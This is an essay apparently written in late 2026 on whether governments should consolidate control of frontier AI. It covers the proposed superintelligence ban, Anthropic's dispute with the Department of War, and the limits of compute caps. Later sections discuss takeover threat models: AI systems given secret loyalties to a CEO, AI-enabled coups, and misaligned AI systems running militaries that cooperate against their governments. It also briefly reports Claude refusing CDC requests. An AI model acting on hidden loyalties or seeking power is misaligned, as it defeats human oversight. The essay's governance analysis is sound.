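On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar published the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act twenty days later. The act would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them.

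*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the word suggests, including systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a wide range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model Astra might already qualify as artificial general intelligence.

The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors themselves said today's models can automate research, so the ban would cover systems already in use.

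The banned traits belong to models, so officials could not enforce these rules by counting chips. The new department would have to test models throughout their development, and would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities or the destruction of a banned system. Individuals could face 20 years in prison for reckless or deliberate violations, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors do not mention compensation in their summary.

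Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). It will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support.

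On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the dangers of AI (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). If the nonprofits won, a judge could forbid certain training without changing who owns the chips, and could punish a company that disobeyed. But a court has no inspectors, so the nonprofits would have to discover a secret training run themselves, probably through an employee.

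## Anthropic, the US Department of War and the monopoly on force, 2026

In February 2026 the US government tried to force Anthropic, the frontier AI company that makes the Claude models, to change its terms for the military. It did so without any new law or treaty. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, was over two restrictions in a contract, but several commentators thought the real issue was whether a state can let a private company hold so much power.

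### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In July 2025 the department agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years. Officials could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose and attack targets without a human decision.

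Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently and offered to help the department improve their reliability.

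Anthropic could not enforce either limit itself. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter a model or switch it off after delivery.

In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and told him his concerns were understandable, but the department had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. Amodei had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

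Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth also threatened to get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He refused on 26 February.

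The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the department and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

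The department wanted to use Claude without restrictions, but nobody tried to take any chips. By threatening to invoke the Defense Production Act, Hegseth claimed command, because officials would have decided what Anthropic had to supply. The department accused Anthropic of wanting command over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that the company had asked for an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other say in operations.

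Anthropic was a supplier limiting what the state did with a product it had bought, whereas earlier rulers had tried to limit what their subjects did with weapons.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could still have cut off Anthropic's computing capacity without the government seizing any chips. The company rents that capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts. If they had obeyed the ban as he wrote it, they would have stopped renting chips to Anthropic.

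### Two courts and two laws

The department labelled Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the secretary keep a risky supplier out of sensitive military systems. The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to decisions under that act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

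Lin, a Biden appointee, heard the case in California. She temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them on 27 August. The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By August the government had backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic, for which it cited the company's criticism in the press.

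Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract. But she accepted that the department could buy AI from whomever it liked.

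Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, sided with the department and objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse such a contract, but a weaker reason to tell other companies not to deal with the supplier.

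The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the department from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, in the majority. Karen Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

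*US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the majority's reasons. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. Katsas wrote that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance such risks. Lin had looked at one case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which Claude refused government requests. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, Anthropic had worked to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

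| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Other measures under challenge | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | None |
| Did the evidence show a security risk? | No | Yes, with "ample support" |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
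| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The rulings have compatible results. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but it cannot rely on either law to make its suppliers stop all business with Anthropic. Lin held that such a ban was illegal, and the D.C. Circuit did not have to consider it. Government lawyers had already backed away from the ban in court. They said that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

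Before the second ruling, Just Security argued that courts have strong reasons to accept the military's judgment that a product is unsuitable for sensitive work, but much less reason to defer when officials use a security power to punish a company for its public advocacy. The two courts disagreed about which of these had happened. Both were judging the same officials over the same few weeks, so the difference between the statutes cannot fully explain their disagreement about motive.

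On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that date Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The department's exclusion of Claude stands unless the full court intervenes.

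### The argument that the company must submit

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, gave the most influential defence of the government's aims in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which he published just after the February announcements. He called Hegseth's measures extreme and doubted that they were legal, but thought that some such clash was bound to come. His argument has four premises:

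1. Rules matter only where somebody has the power to enforce them. International law, he argued, cannot restrain a state stronger than its accusers.
2. Some weapons change what a state is able to do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it cannot safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may become that powerful. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".
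4. No state will tolerate an independent power of this kind inside its borders. If a private company built nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, the government would have every reason to destroy it.

Thompson concluded that the United States had only two options. Anthropic accepts a subordinate position and leaves decisions about its models to Congress and the president, or the government "either destroys Anthropic or removes Amodei".

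Thompson admitted that current models did not rival the US military, so his argument depends on how AI develops. The fourth premise is a prediction about how states behave, and it can be true even if the state is behaving badly. Thompson acknowledged this when he agreed that elected leaders should control the military but called his own case "much more basic and brutal".

The argument is weakest where it moves from nuclear weapons to this contract. A company that threatened to use a bomb would be a rival power, whereas Anthropic was declining to sell a product for two purposes and offering to help the department switch to another supplier. Amodei had also written that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But refusing to sell an essential product that nobody else makes can become a form of power. In February Hegseth said that he had plenty of alternatives, so Anthropic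 did not yet have that power over him.

Thompson also supports open-weight models, because he thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI. He therefore objects to one private group holding the strongest systems, but he would not want the state to be the only holder either, so his position is quite different from support for a monopoly on force.

Noah Smith, an economics writer who counts Amodei as a friend, took the argument further in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. He pointed out that Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs, because a government that a private militia could defeat could no longer govern. He argued that if a few companies controlled superintelligent systems, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would be "warlords", and existing governments would have to obey them. Smith thought Anthropic could only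 try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to its monopoly on the use of force, and he recommended submission.

Weber's definition is looser than Smith's because it allows a state to let other people hold arms, and companies already build missiles and warships for governments. Smith was worried about a company strong enough to beat the state, and a company can own something dangerous without being that strong. In his article he also raised a milder option, asking why the government does not regulate AI agents as it does other weapons. Gun makers stay in private hands under such rules.

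Much therefore depends on whether "submit" means obeying laws that Congress passes or selling to the military on whatever terms the secretary of war sets. Anthropic objected only to the latter.

### Property, dependence and the law

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who joined a brief on Anthropic's side, accepted part of the department's case. In a post that Smith quotes, he wrote that private firms probably should not set policy for the military, and that the military probably should not agree to let them. But he noted that the Biden and Trump administrations had both agreed to these terms. He thought the department should have canceled the contract and said publicly that such limits were unacceptable. By trying to ruin the company instead, he argued, it had signaled to every investor that it would end a business that refused its terms. Ball considered this an attack on private property and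 expected anyone who dealt with the government to face the same threat.

Ball's reply concerns how a state takes control of frontier AI, and does not dispute that it may one day need to. Lin's ruling followed similar lines. Thompson could answer that no government will wait for procedure when it fears a rival. But in February the department had a lawful way to end the contract, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. As Lawfare noted, dropping a supplier takes no extraordinary powers.

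The political scientist Henry Farrell asked why the government needed Anthropic enough to threaten it. In *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?* (Programmable Mutter), written before the designation, he drew on research by the sociologist Marion Fourcade and others to argue that the American state has contracted out so much of its work that it can no longer do some basic tasks alone. An administration that wants both to outsource more and to give orders from the top will keep running into suppliers with their own wishes. Farrell's example was Starlink, Musk's satellite network, which Ukraine relied on after the Russian invasion. When Musk threatened to stop paying for the service, a senior Pentagon official had to plead with him for a few more weeks.

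Farrell also warned the administration's allies in the technology industry that if Trump could use the Defense Production Act to dictate terms to Anthropic, a later Democratic president could do the same to Musk or to Palantir, the data company whose software is deeply embedded in the government. He did not favor using the act. His argument suggests that punishing one supplier does little to reduce the state's dependence on suppliers in general.

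In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier thought Amodei's stand was mostly posturing, since Anthropic had known what it was getting into when it took military money and partnered with Palantir. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably insist on products that met its needs, and objected only to its threats. They argued that if Americans do not want AI used for mass surveillance or autonomous killing, Congress should forbid the military to use it for these purposes. If Americans do not want officials to bully companies, they added, Congress should strengthen the law on government purchasing.

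Legislation is the most convincing answer to Thompson's complaint that nobody elected Amodei, because a law would bind the department and every supplier, while a contract binds only the company that insisted on it. But passing a law takes time, and as of March Congress had not done so. Until it does, "any lawful use" permits whatever existing laws don't forbid, which is what worried Amodei about surveillance.

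Sanders and Schneier were less convincing when they argued that the leading models were nearly interchangeable and that the Pentagon could easily replace Claude. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered first for defensive cybersecurity work, and within weeks news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it. Lin noted that the government gave no evidence to explain why it wanted to work with a company it called an intolerable risk. The most likely reason is that Mythos could do things other models could not, which supports Farrell's view of dependence.

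Another objection is that the government punished only one firm, although Hegseth's "any lawful use" rule applied to every AI supplier. If he had been defending the state's monopoly on force, every company with a model as strong as Claude would have been a danger. Yet OpenAI and Google kept all their models and chips, and OpenAI gained a contract. Sanders and Schneier point out that Altman promised to uphold the same principles that had got Anthropic into trouble. A defender of the department could reply that only Anthropic had refused. In that case the department would have been demanding obedience, which would not protect the government if an obedient company later changed its mind.

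### Whether a company could outgrow the state

Thompson and Smith both assume that an AI company could come to rival a government, but neither explains how. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from AI, does so in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). In June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within a few months of one another in AI development. If AI speeds up AI research enormously, a company a few months ahead could build systems far stronger than anyone else's, because it would make much more progress in those months.

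Cotra thinks such a company could gain power in two ways without first raising an army. It might sell its AI to the police and the armed forces, who would need it to defend themselves against other AI. If the company had trained the models to obey its chief executive, the government would depend on agents loyal to someone else. Or the company might keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

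Cotra's scenario depends on how fast AI research accelerates, which nobody knows. If the acceleration is gradual, rivals and governments have time to catch up, and her argument is much weaker. She thinks that keeping several companies level with one another would tighten the race and leave them less time to make their models safe, so she prefers two rules. Companies would have to sell any model that they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. An outside body would check that companies followed both rules.

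Her second rule would settle the question behind the Anthropic dispute in the government's favour, because a model trained to follow the law would carry out any lawful surveillance. The content of the law would then matter even more than it does now, so Cotra's proposal needs the reforms that Sanders and Schneier want. Both rules would leave the chips and models privately owned but restrict what their owners can do with them.

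In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argues that AI companies hold a weapon of mass destruction and that who controls it is a "sovereignty question". He wrote the piece because readers had taken an earlier column as a call to rescue the companies with public money. France paid heavily for the industries it nationalised in the 1980s, but Ackerman would confiscate the companies without paying their owners, and suggests the Defense Production Act as the means. He also has reasons beyond military power, as he distrusts the companies' leaders and expects their products to destroy many office jobs.

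Confiscation would be much harder than he implies. The Defense Production Act lets the government get products, and the government would owe fair compensation if it took the companies. Ackerman also worries that AI companies are becoming part of the security state. Handing their models to the government would put Claude under the officials who had wanted its limits on surveillance removed, unless Congress changed the law first.

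Adam Thierer opposes every kind of government ownership in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), including partial stakes, which he counts as "soft" nationalisation. By June 2026 Senator Sanders had proposed that the government own half of each big AI company. Trump officials had reportedly held early talks with companies like OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profits, although the Pentagon still called Anthropic a security risk.

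Thierer mainly argues that competition is how people discover which ideas work. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which firms to support and which designs to develop, and he expects innovation and free speech to suffer. He would deal with the dangers through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. The administration's treatment of Anthropic gives him some support, because a government willing to punish a supplier for its views could do so more easily as its owner. But he assumes that several companies will stay close together, and Cotra worries that one of them will pull ahead.

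## How far the historical cases apply to AI computing capacity

A government that tried to move frontier AI compute from several companies to one public or jointly supervised holder would have some advantages over early modern rulers. It could find the biggest data centres more easily than General Wade found hidden swords, and no AI company can yet fight an army. It would also have problems that no king faced, because anyone can copy a published model and the chips earn money for their owners.

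| Feature | Private armies | AI companies in 2026 | Effect on consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Castles and cannon were easy to find, swords easy to hide | Large data centres are easy to find, small ones and model files easy to hide | Helps, but less each year |
| Copying | Smiths had to make every weapon | Anyone can copy a published model | Hinders |
| Income | Retainers cost their lord money | Chips earn money | Raises the price |
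| Dependence | Rulers needed the lords' men | Governments need the companies' models and staff | Hinders |
| Foreign rivals | Rulers kept their frontier forts | Governments want to stay ahead of each other | Hinders |
| Resistance | Lords could fight | Companies can sue and lobby, and their staff can leave | Helps |
| Limits on the winner | Soldiers could refuse orders | AI systems might not | Weakens the case for a single holder |

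### Data centres and model files

As long as frontier training needs large sites, a company can no more hide its main data centres than a lord could hide a castle, which makes it easier for a state to consolidate control. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Suppliers, lenders and power companies all know about purchases on that scale.

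Smaller quantities are harder to follow. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by MIRI's draft treaty, $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s, enough for ten sites of the size that satellites reliably find. A chip register started now would therefore be missing many chips.

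Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are a much bigger obstacle because they fit in a file. A contractor demolished the castle at Mérens in eight days, and nobody could have rebuilt it quickly, but no official can destroy every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the top open-weight score on an index that puts old and new models on a common scale, then counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the top open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.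 These gaps grow every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

Other measures show a longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

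If the American government took over its frontier AI companies today, within a year people could probably still download models as good as those now on sale, most likely from a Chinese developer outside American control. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Even MIRI's draft treaty, the strictest of the plans for limiting compute, would not restrict such a chip.

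A cap would still limit scale. Someone who downloads a model can run only as many copies as their chips allow, and an organisation that wants 100,000 copies working at once needs a data centre.

### What falling costs do to a cap

The same chips can do more every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later a newer model did so for 0.04 cents. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of ability is new, and about fivefold a year two years later.

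These figures are for running finished models, so they do not show how much compute someone would need to train a new one. They still matter for a cap because chips are used to run models as well as train them. If the whole fall in price came from better models and software, a fixed group of chips could do 13 times as much work of a given difficulty after one year and about 170 times as much after two. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so the real gain is smaller.

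In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) uses 21,024 posted prices and a different measure of quality, and finds that the quality-adjusted price fell by roughly half in a year, far less than 13-fold. The price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because newer models use many more tokens (the word fragments AI companies charge for) to finish a job. The measured rate of decline also changed a great deal when Zhu left out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data. But a person trying to evade a cap can choose an older model that is good enough, so the cost of a fixed ability matters more here than what the average customer spends.

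The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten frontier companies less than they appear to, because those companies' own models keep getting cheaper to run. That may reassure investors, but it doesn't help a government that wants to limit what people can do with a small number of chips.

Early modern military limits could stay unchanged for longer than a limit on AI computing capacity could. The shogun's rule of one castle per domain meant much the same in 1800 as in 1615, but officials would have to keep lowering a limit of 16 H100s, and would soon be inspecting universities and small firms. A cap could give governments more time, but it would become more intrusive the longer it lasted.

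### Training across scattered sites

Training across many small sites would weaken a cap further. The chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections and is one reason companies put them in one building. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method that works with slower connections because each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes.

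A large company can train one model across several of its own data centres, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023, but inspectors could still find each building. A training run by the start-up Prime Intellect in late 2024 would have been much harder to spot. The company trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 14 machines at a time, spread over three continents. Each machine had eight H100 chips, half the number that MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep undeclared.

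Researchers usually estimate training compute as six operations per parameter per token of text. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's draft would require inspectors' approval. A treaty could forbid such a run, but inspectors searching for large clusters would find only separate machines, each below the limit.

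Prime Intellect's run took 42 days. At that speed the same machines would need nearly two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, and the model was far weaker than the best of its time. Prime Intellect also trained in the open with volunteers, while people breaking a treaty would have to recruit partners who kept quiet. Developers have probably improved the method in the two years since. For now, scattered training is more useful for evading small limits than for competing at the frontier. It would matter more if a government kept lowering the cap, because a few machines can reach a lower limit more easily.

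### Taking away something that earns money

A lord had to pay to keep retainers, whereas AI chips earn their owners income from customers who use the models running on them. A government that took the chips would have to compensate the owners for lost business as well as hardware, and their customers would lose a service they paid for.

The East India Company's army is a closer match, because the Company paid for it with taxes from the land it had conquered. Parliament took control of how the army was used long before it took over the army. A government could similarly leave the chips with the companies and limit only what they train, which would cost far less than buying the chips.

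Even that could remove a large part of a company's income. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of ability until competitors catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at the start. A company that could no longer train better models would soon lose that extra income, because its rivals would catch up. Its owners would keep every chip but lose much of the business's value, so they would have a strong reason to fight the rule in court and in Congress, and a good claim to compensation.

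The American government could probably afford to buy out the owners of frontier AI businesses, so cost makes consolidation harder but does not rule it out. If the owners of three such businesses accepted $1 trillion per business, the $3 trillion total would be more than half of one year's federal revenue, which is about $5 trillion. Japan's government gave its former warriors bonds worth nearly three times its yearly revenue and survived. Voters might still object to paying rich shareholders, and the government would be buying assets that lose value quickly as chips age.

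### Governments without a rival capacity

Rulers who disarmed nobles usually already had their own soldiers or raised them during the struggle, as Elizabeth I did with her county militia. By contrast, no government seems to have trained a model near the frontier itself. The leading models in Raschka's comparison, open and closed, all come from companies. The National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos while the Department of War was trying to exclude the company from its systems.

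A government could seize a data centre and still lack the people who know how to use it, which makes it harder to consolidate control. AI researchers could leave more easily than the East India Company's European soldiers did in 1859, because companies in other countries would hire them.

A state could build its own computing capacity before taking anyone else's. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposes something similar for a different purpose in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He wants universities, companies and public funders to create a research commons with frontier-scale compute, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private lab. He objects to a few companies deciding who may do what, and would probably object as much to a government doing so.

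The proposal illustrates how hard it would be to catch up. Konwinski writes that training a new version of a frontier model costs billions of dollars, and that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. He hopes that a smaller budget would push its researchers towards ideas that the companies overlook. Even without leading the field, a public lab would give a government staff who could judge what the companies told it, and somewhere for researchers to work if a company refused to cooperate. Elizabeth's militia was similarly useful before it could have beaten a foreign army.

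### What a state in a race would spare

In 1626 Louis XIII ordered the demolition of castles inside France but spared those on the frontier, because he needed them against Spain. He could separate the two by location. A government competing with another over AI could not divide its companies this way, because the strongest ones, which it would want to keep, are also the ones it has most reason to control. The companies that might one day rival the American government, for example, are the same ones it relies on to stay ahead of China.

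US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this would probably spare the leading developers, help them get chips, and apply its strictest rules to smaller firms or foreign buyers. It might also favour a single national project if it thought pooling the companies' compute would be faster. Competition can therefore encourage consolidation, but only in forms meant to keep the country ahead.

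The US and Chinese governments would each have less to fear from limiting their own companies if the other did the same. President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI, but did not agree to limit anyone's compute. In September they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, which China's Xinhua also reported in *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each country would have to tell the other.

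On 16 November, three days before the next meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. The new rules covered chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers could rent. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

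Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In this history's terms, that would restrict use in one field, but not possession or command. Neither government would need to count the other's chips or let inspectors into its data centres, and neither has said how it would check the other's compliance. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

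The closest precedent for a joint limit is the Declaration of Paris of 1856, in which seven powers jointly gave up privateering. Britain, which had the largest navy, agreed, but the United States, which had a small one, refused. If the same pattern holds, the country that feels it is behind in AI will be harder to persuade, and American chip controls give China a reason to feel that way. Talks between the two governments have so far made it easier for them to warn each other of an accident, but neither has become more willing to give up its own computing capacity.

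### Owners, staff and investors

Powell's theory predicts a fight when one side is about to lose its power quickly and cannot trust the other's promises. AI companies' owners have no army, so they would resist in court, lobby Congress or move work abroad, which favours consolidation. American owners also have better protection than Wu Sangui did, because the Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and courts can enforce it. A guaranteed income like the one Parliament gave the East India Company's shareholders in 1833 would probably satisfy many of them.

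The theory may fit better with the roles reversed. If Cotra is right that a leading company could soon become much stronger, the government is the side that expects to weaken. In the earlier example of a crown and a noble dividing 100 a year, suppose the noble's chance of winning a war would rise from 10 to 50 per cent within a year. Fighting now is worth 720 to the crown. If it waits, the noble will demand at least the 400 he could then expect from a war. That leaves the crown at most 600, worth 540 today, or 640 with this year's 100 added. So the crown attacks now, even if the noble sincerely promises to stay loyal.

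That is close to Thompson's claim that no state will tolerate an independent power inside its borders, but it also explains why. The calculation suggests that the crown would have less reason to strike early if the noble grew stronger more slowly, or if the crown could check what he was building. Outside checks on a company's most capable models could therefore protect the company as well as the public.

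Staff are harder to buy out than owners. A government can promise researchers good pay and freedom to publish, but a later administration could cut both once no other employer was competing for their skills. Some researchers would leave before that happened. Bonds would not solve this, because the government needs the researchers' future work. Rewards spread over several years would help only while researchers trusted the government to pay them.

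Investors respond even sooner, because the value of their shares depends on what they expect. A long public plan for consolidation would give them years to withdraw their money, and the companies might have to sell chips or cut research before the government was ready to take over. Guaranteeing a price in advance would reassure investors, but it would also encourage them to overinvest in companies they expected the government to buy.

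Powell's theory is a reason to take power away slowly, so that nobody loses enough at once to make fighting worthwhile. The risk of models spreading is a reason to act quickly, because a company or a disgruntled employee could publish a model's weights during a legal dispute. Parliament took 85 years to bring the East India Company's army under state control, but a government trying to control today's frontier models has closer to one year. It might do better to secure the most capable models' weights at once, leave ownership unchanged, and settle compensation more slowly. Either way, it would have to limit new training separately, because staff would still know how to build such models.

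### The danger of a single holder

Even if a government could do all this, it might be a mistake. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could seize power, even in an established democracy, by using AI systems that are better than the best human experts at things like weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. The most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

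They describe three risks. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that others would struggle to detect. And a few people could have sole access to the most dangerous abilities. Putting all frontier training in one project would, almost by definition, make the third risk worse, and would leave fewer outsiders able to notice the other two.

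Replacing human staff with AI seems especially serious in light of the history of private armies. Everyone who won a monopoly on force in these cases still depended on people who could refuse orders. John Dudley controlled the English government in 1553 and lost it when his fellow councillors deserted him. Most of the Bengal army's regiments turned on the East India Company in 1857, and the Company's European soldiers refused duty two years later. A ruler whose soldiers, clerks and tax collectors were AI systems trained to obey him would not have to worry about being deserted or disobeyed. Early modern rulers could become very powerful, but they still needed people who could refuse. Many of their states later accepted limits, but that is weak evidence of what a government with obedient AI would do.

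The risk is less certain than it may seem from the argument, which assumes that AI will become far more capable, that a government will hand it much of the work of ruling, and that its developers can make it reliably loyal. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that a person attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI to carry it out, which would also make it easy for a system with aims of its own to take power. Cotra similarly worries that if the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both had aims their makers did not intend, they might cooperate against both governments. A foreign rival would therefore not necessarily protect anyone from a national monopoly.

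Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs consolidation. Two of the researchers behind the coup report wrote it, so it is not an independent judgement. A single project could end the race between Western companies, leaving more time for safety work, and might be easier to guard against spies. But officials could slow the work with bureaucracy, fewer teams would try out new ideas, and China might speed up in response. Pooling compute could make progress faster or slower, depending on how well the project was run. Forethought thinks the answer is very unclear, but tentatively concludes that one project would be worse because it would concentrate power. It recommends improving both options, for example with safeguards that would help in either case.

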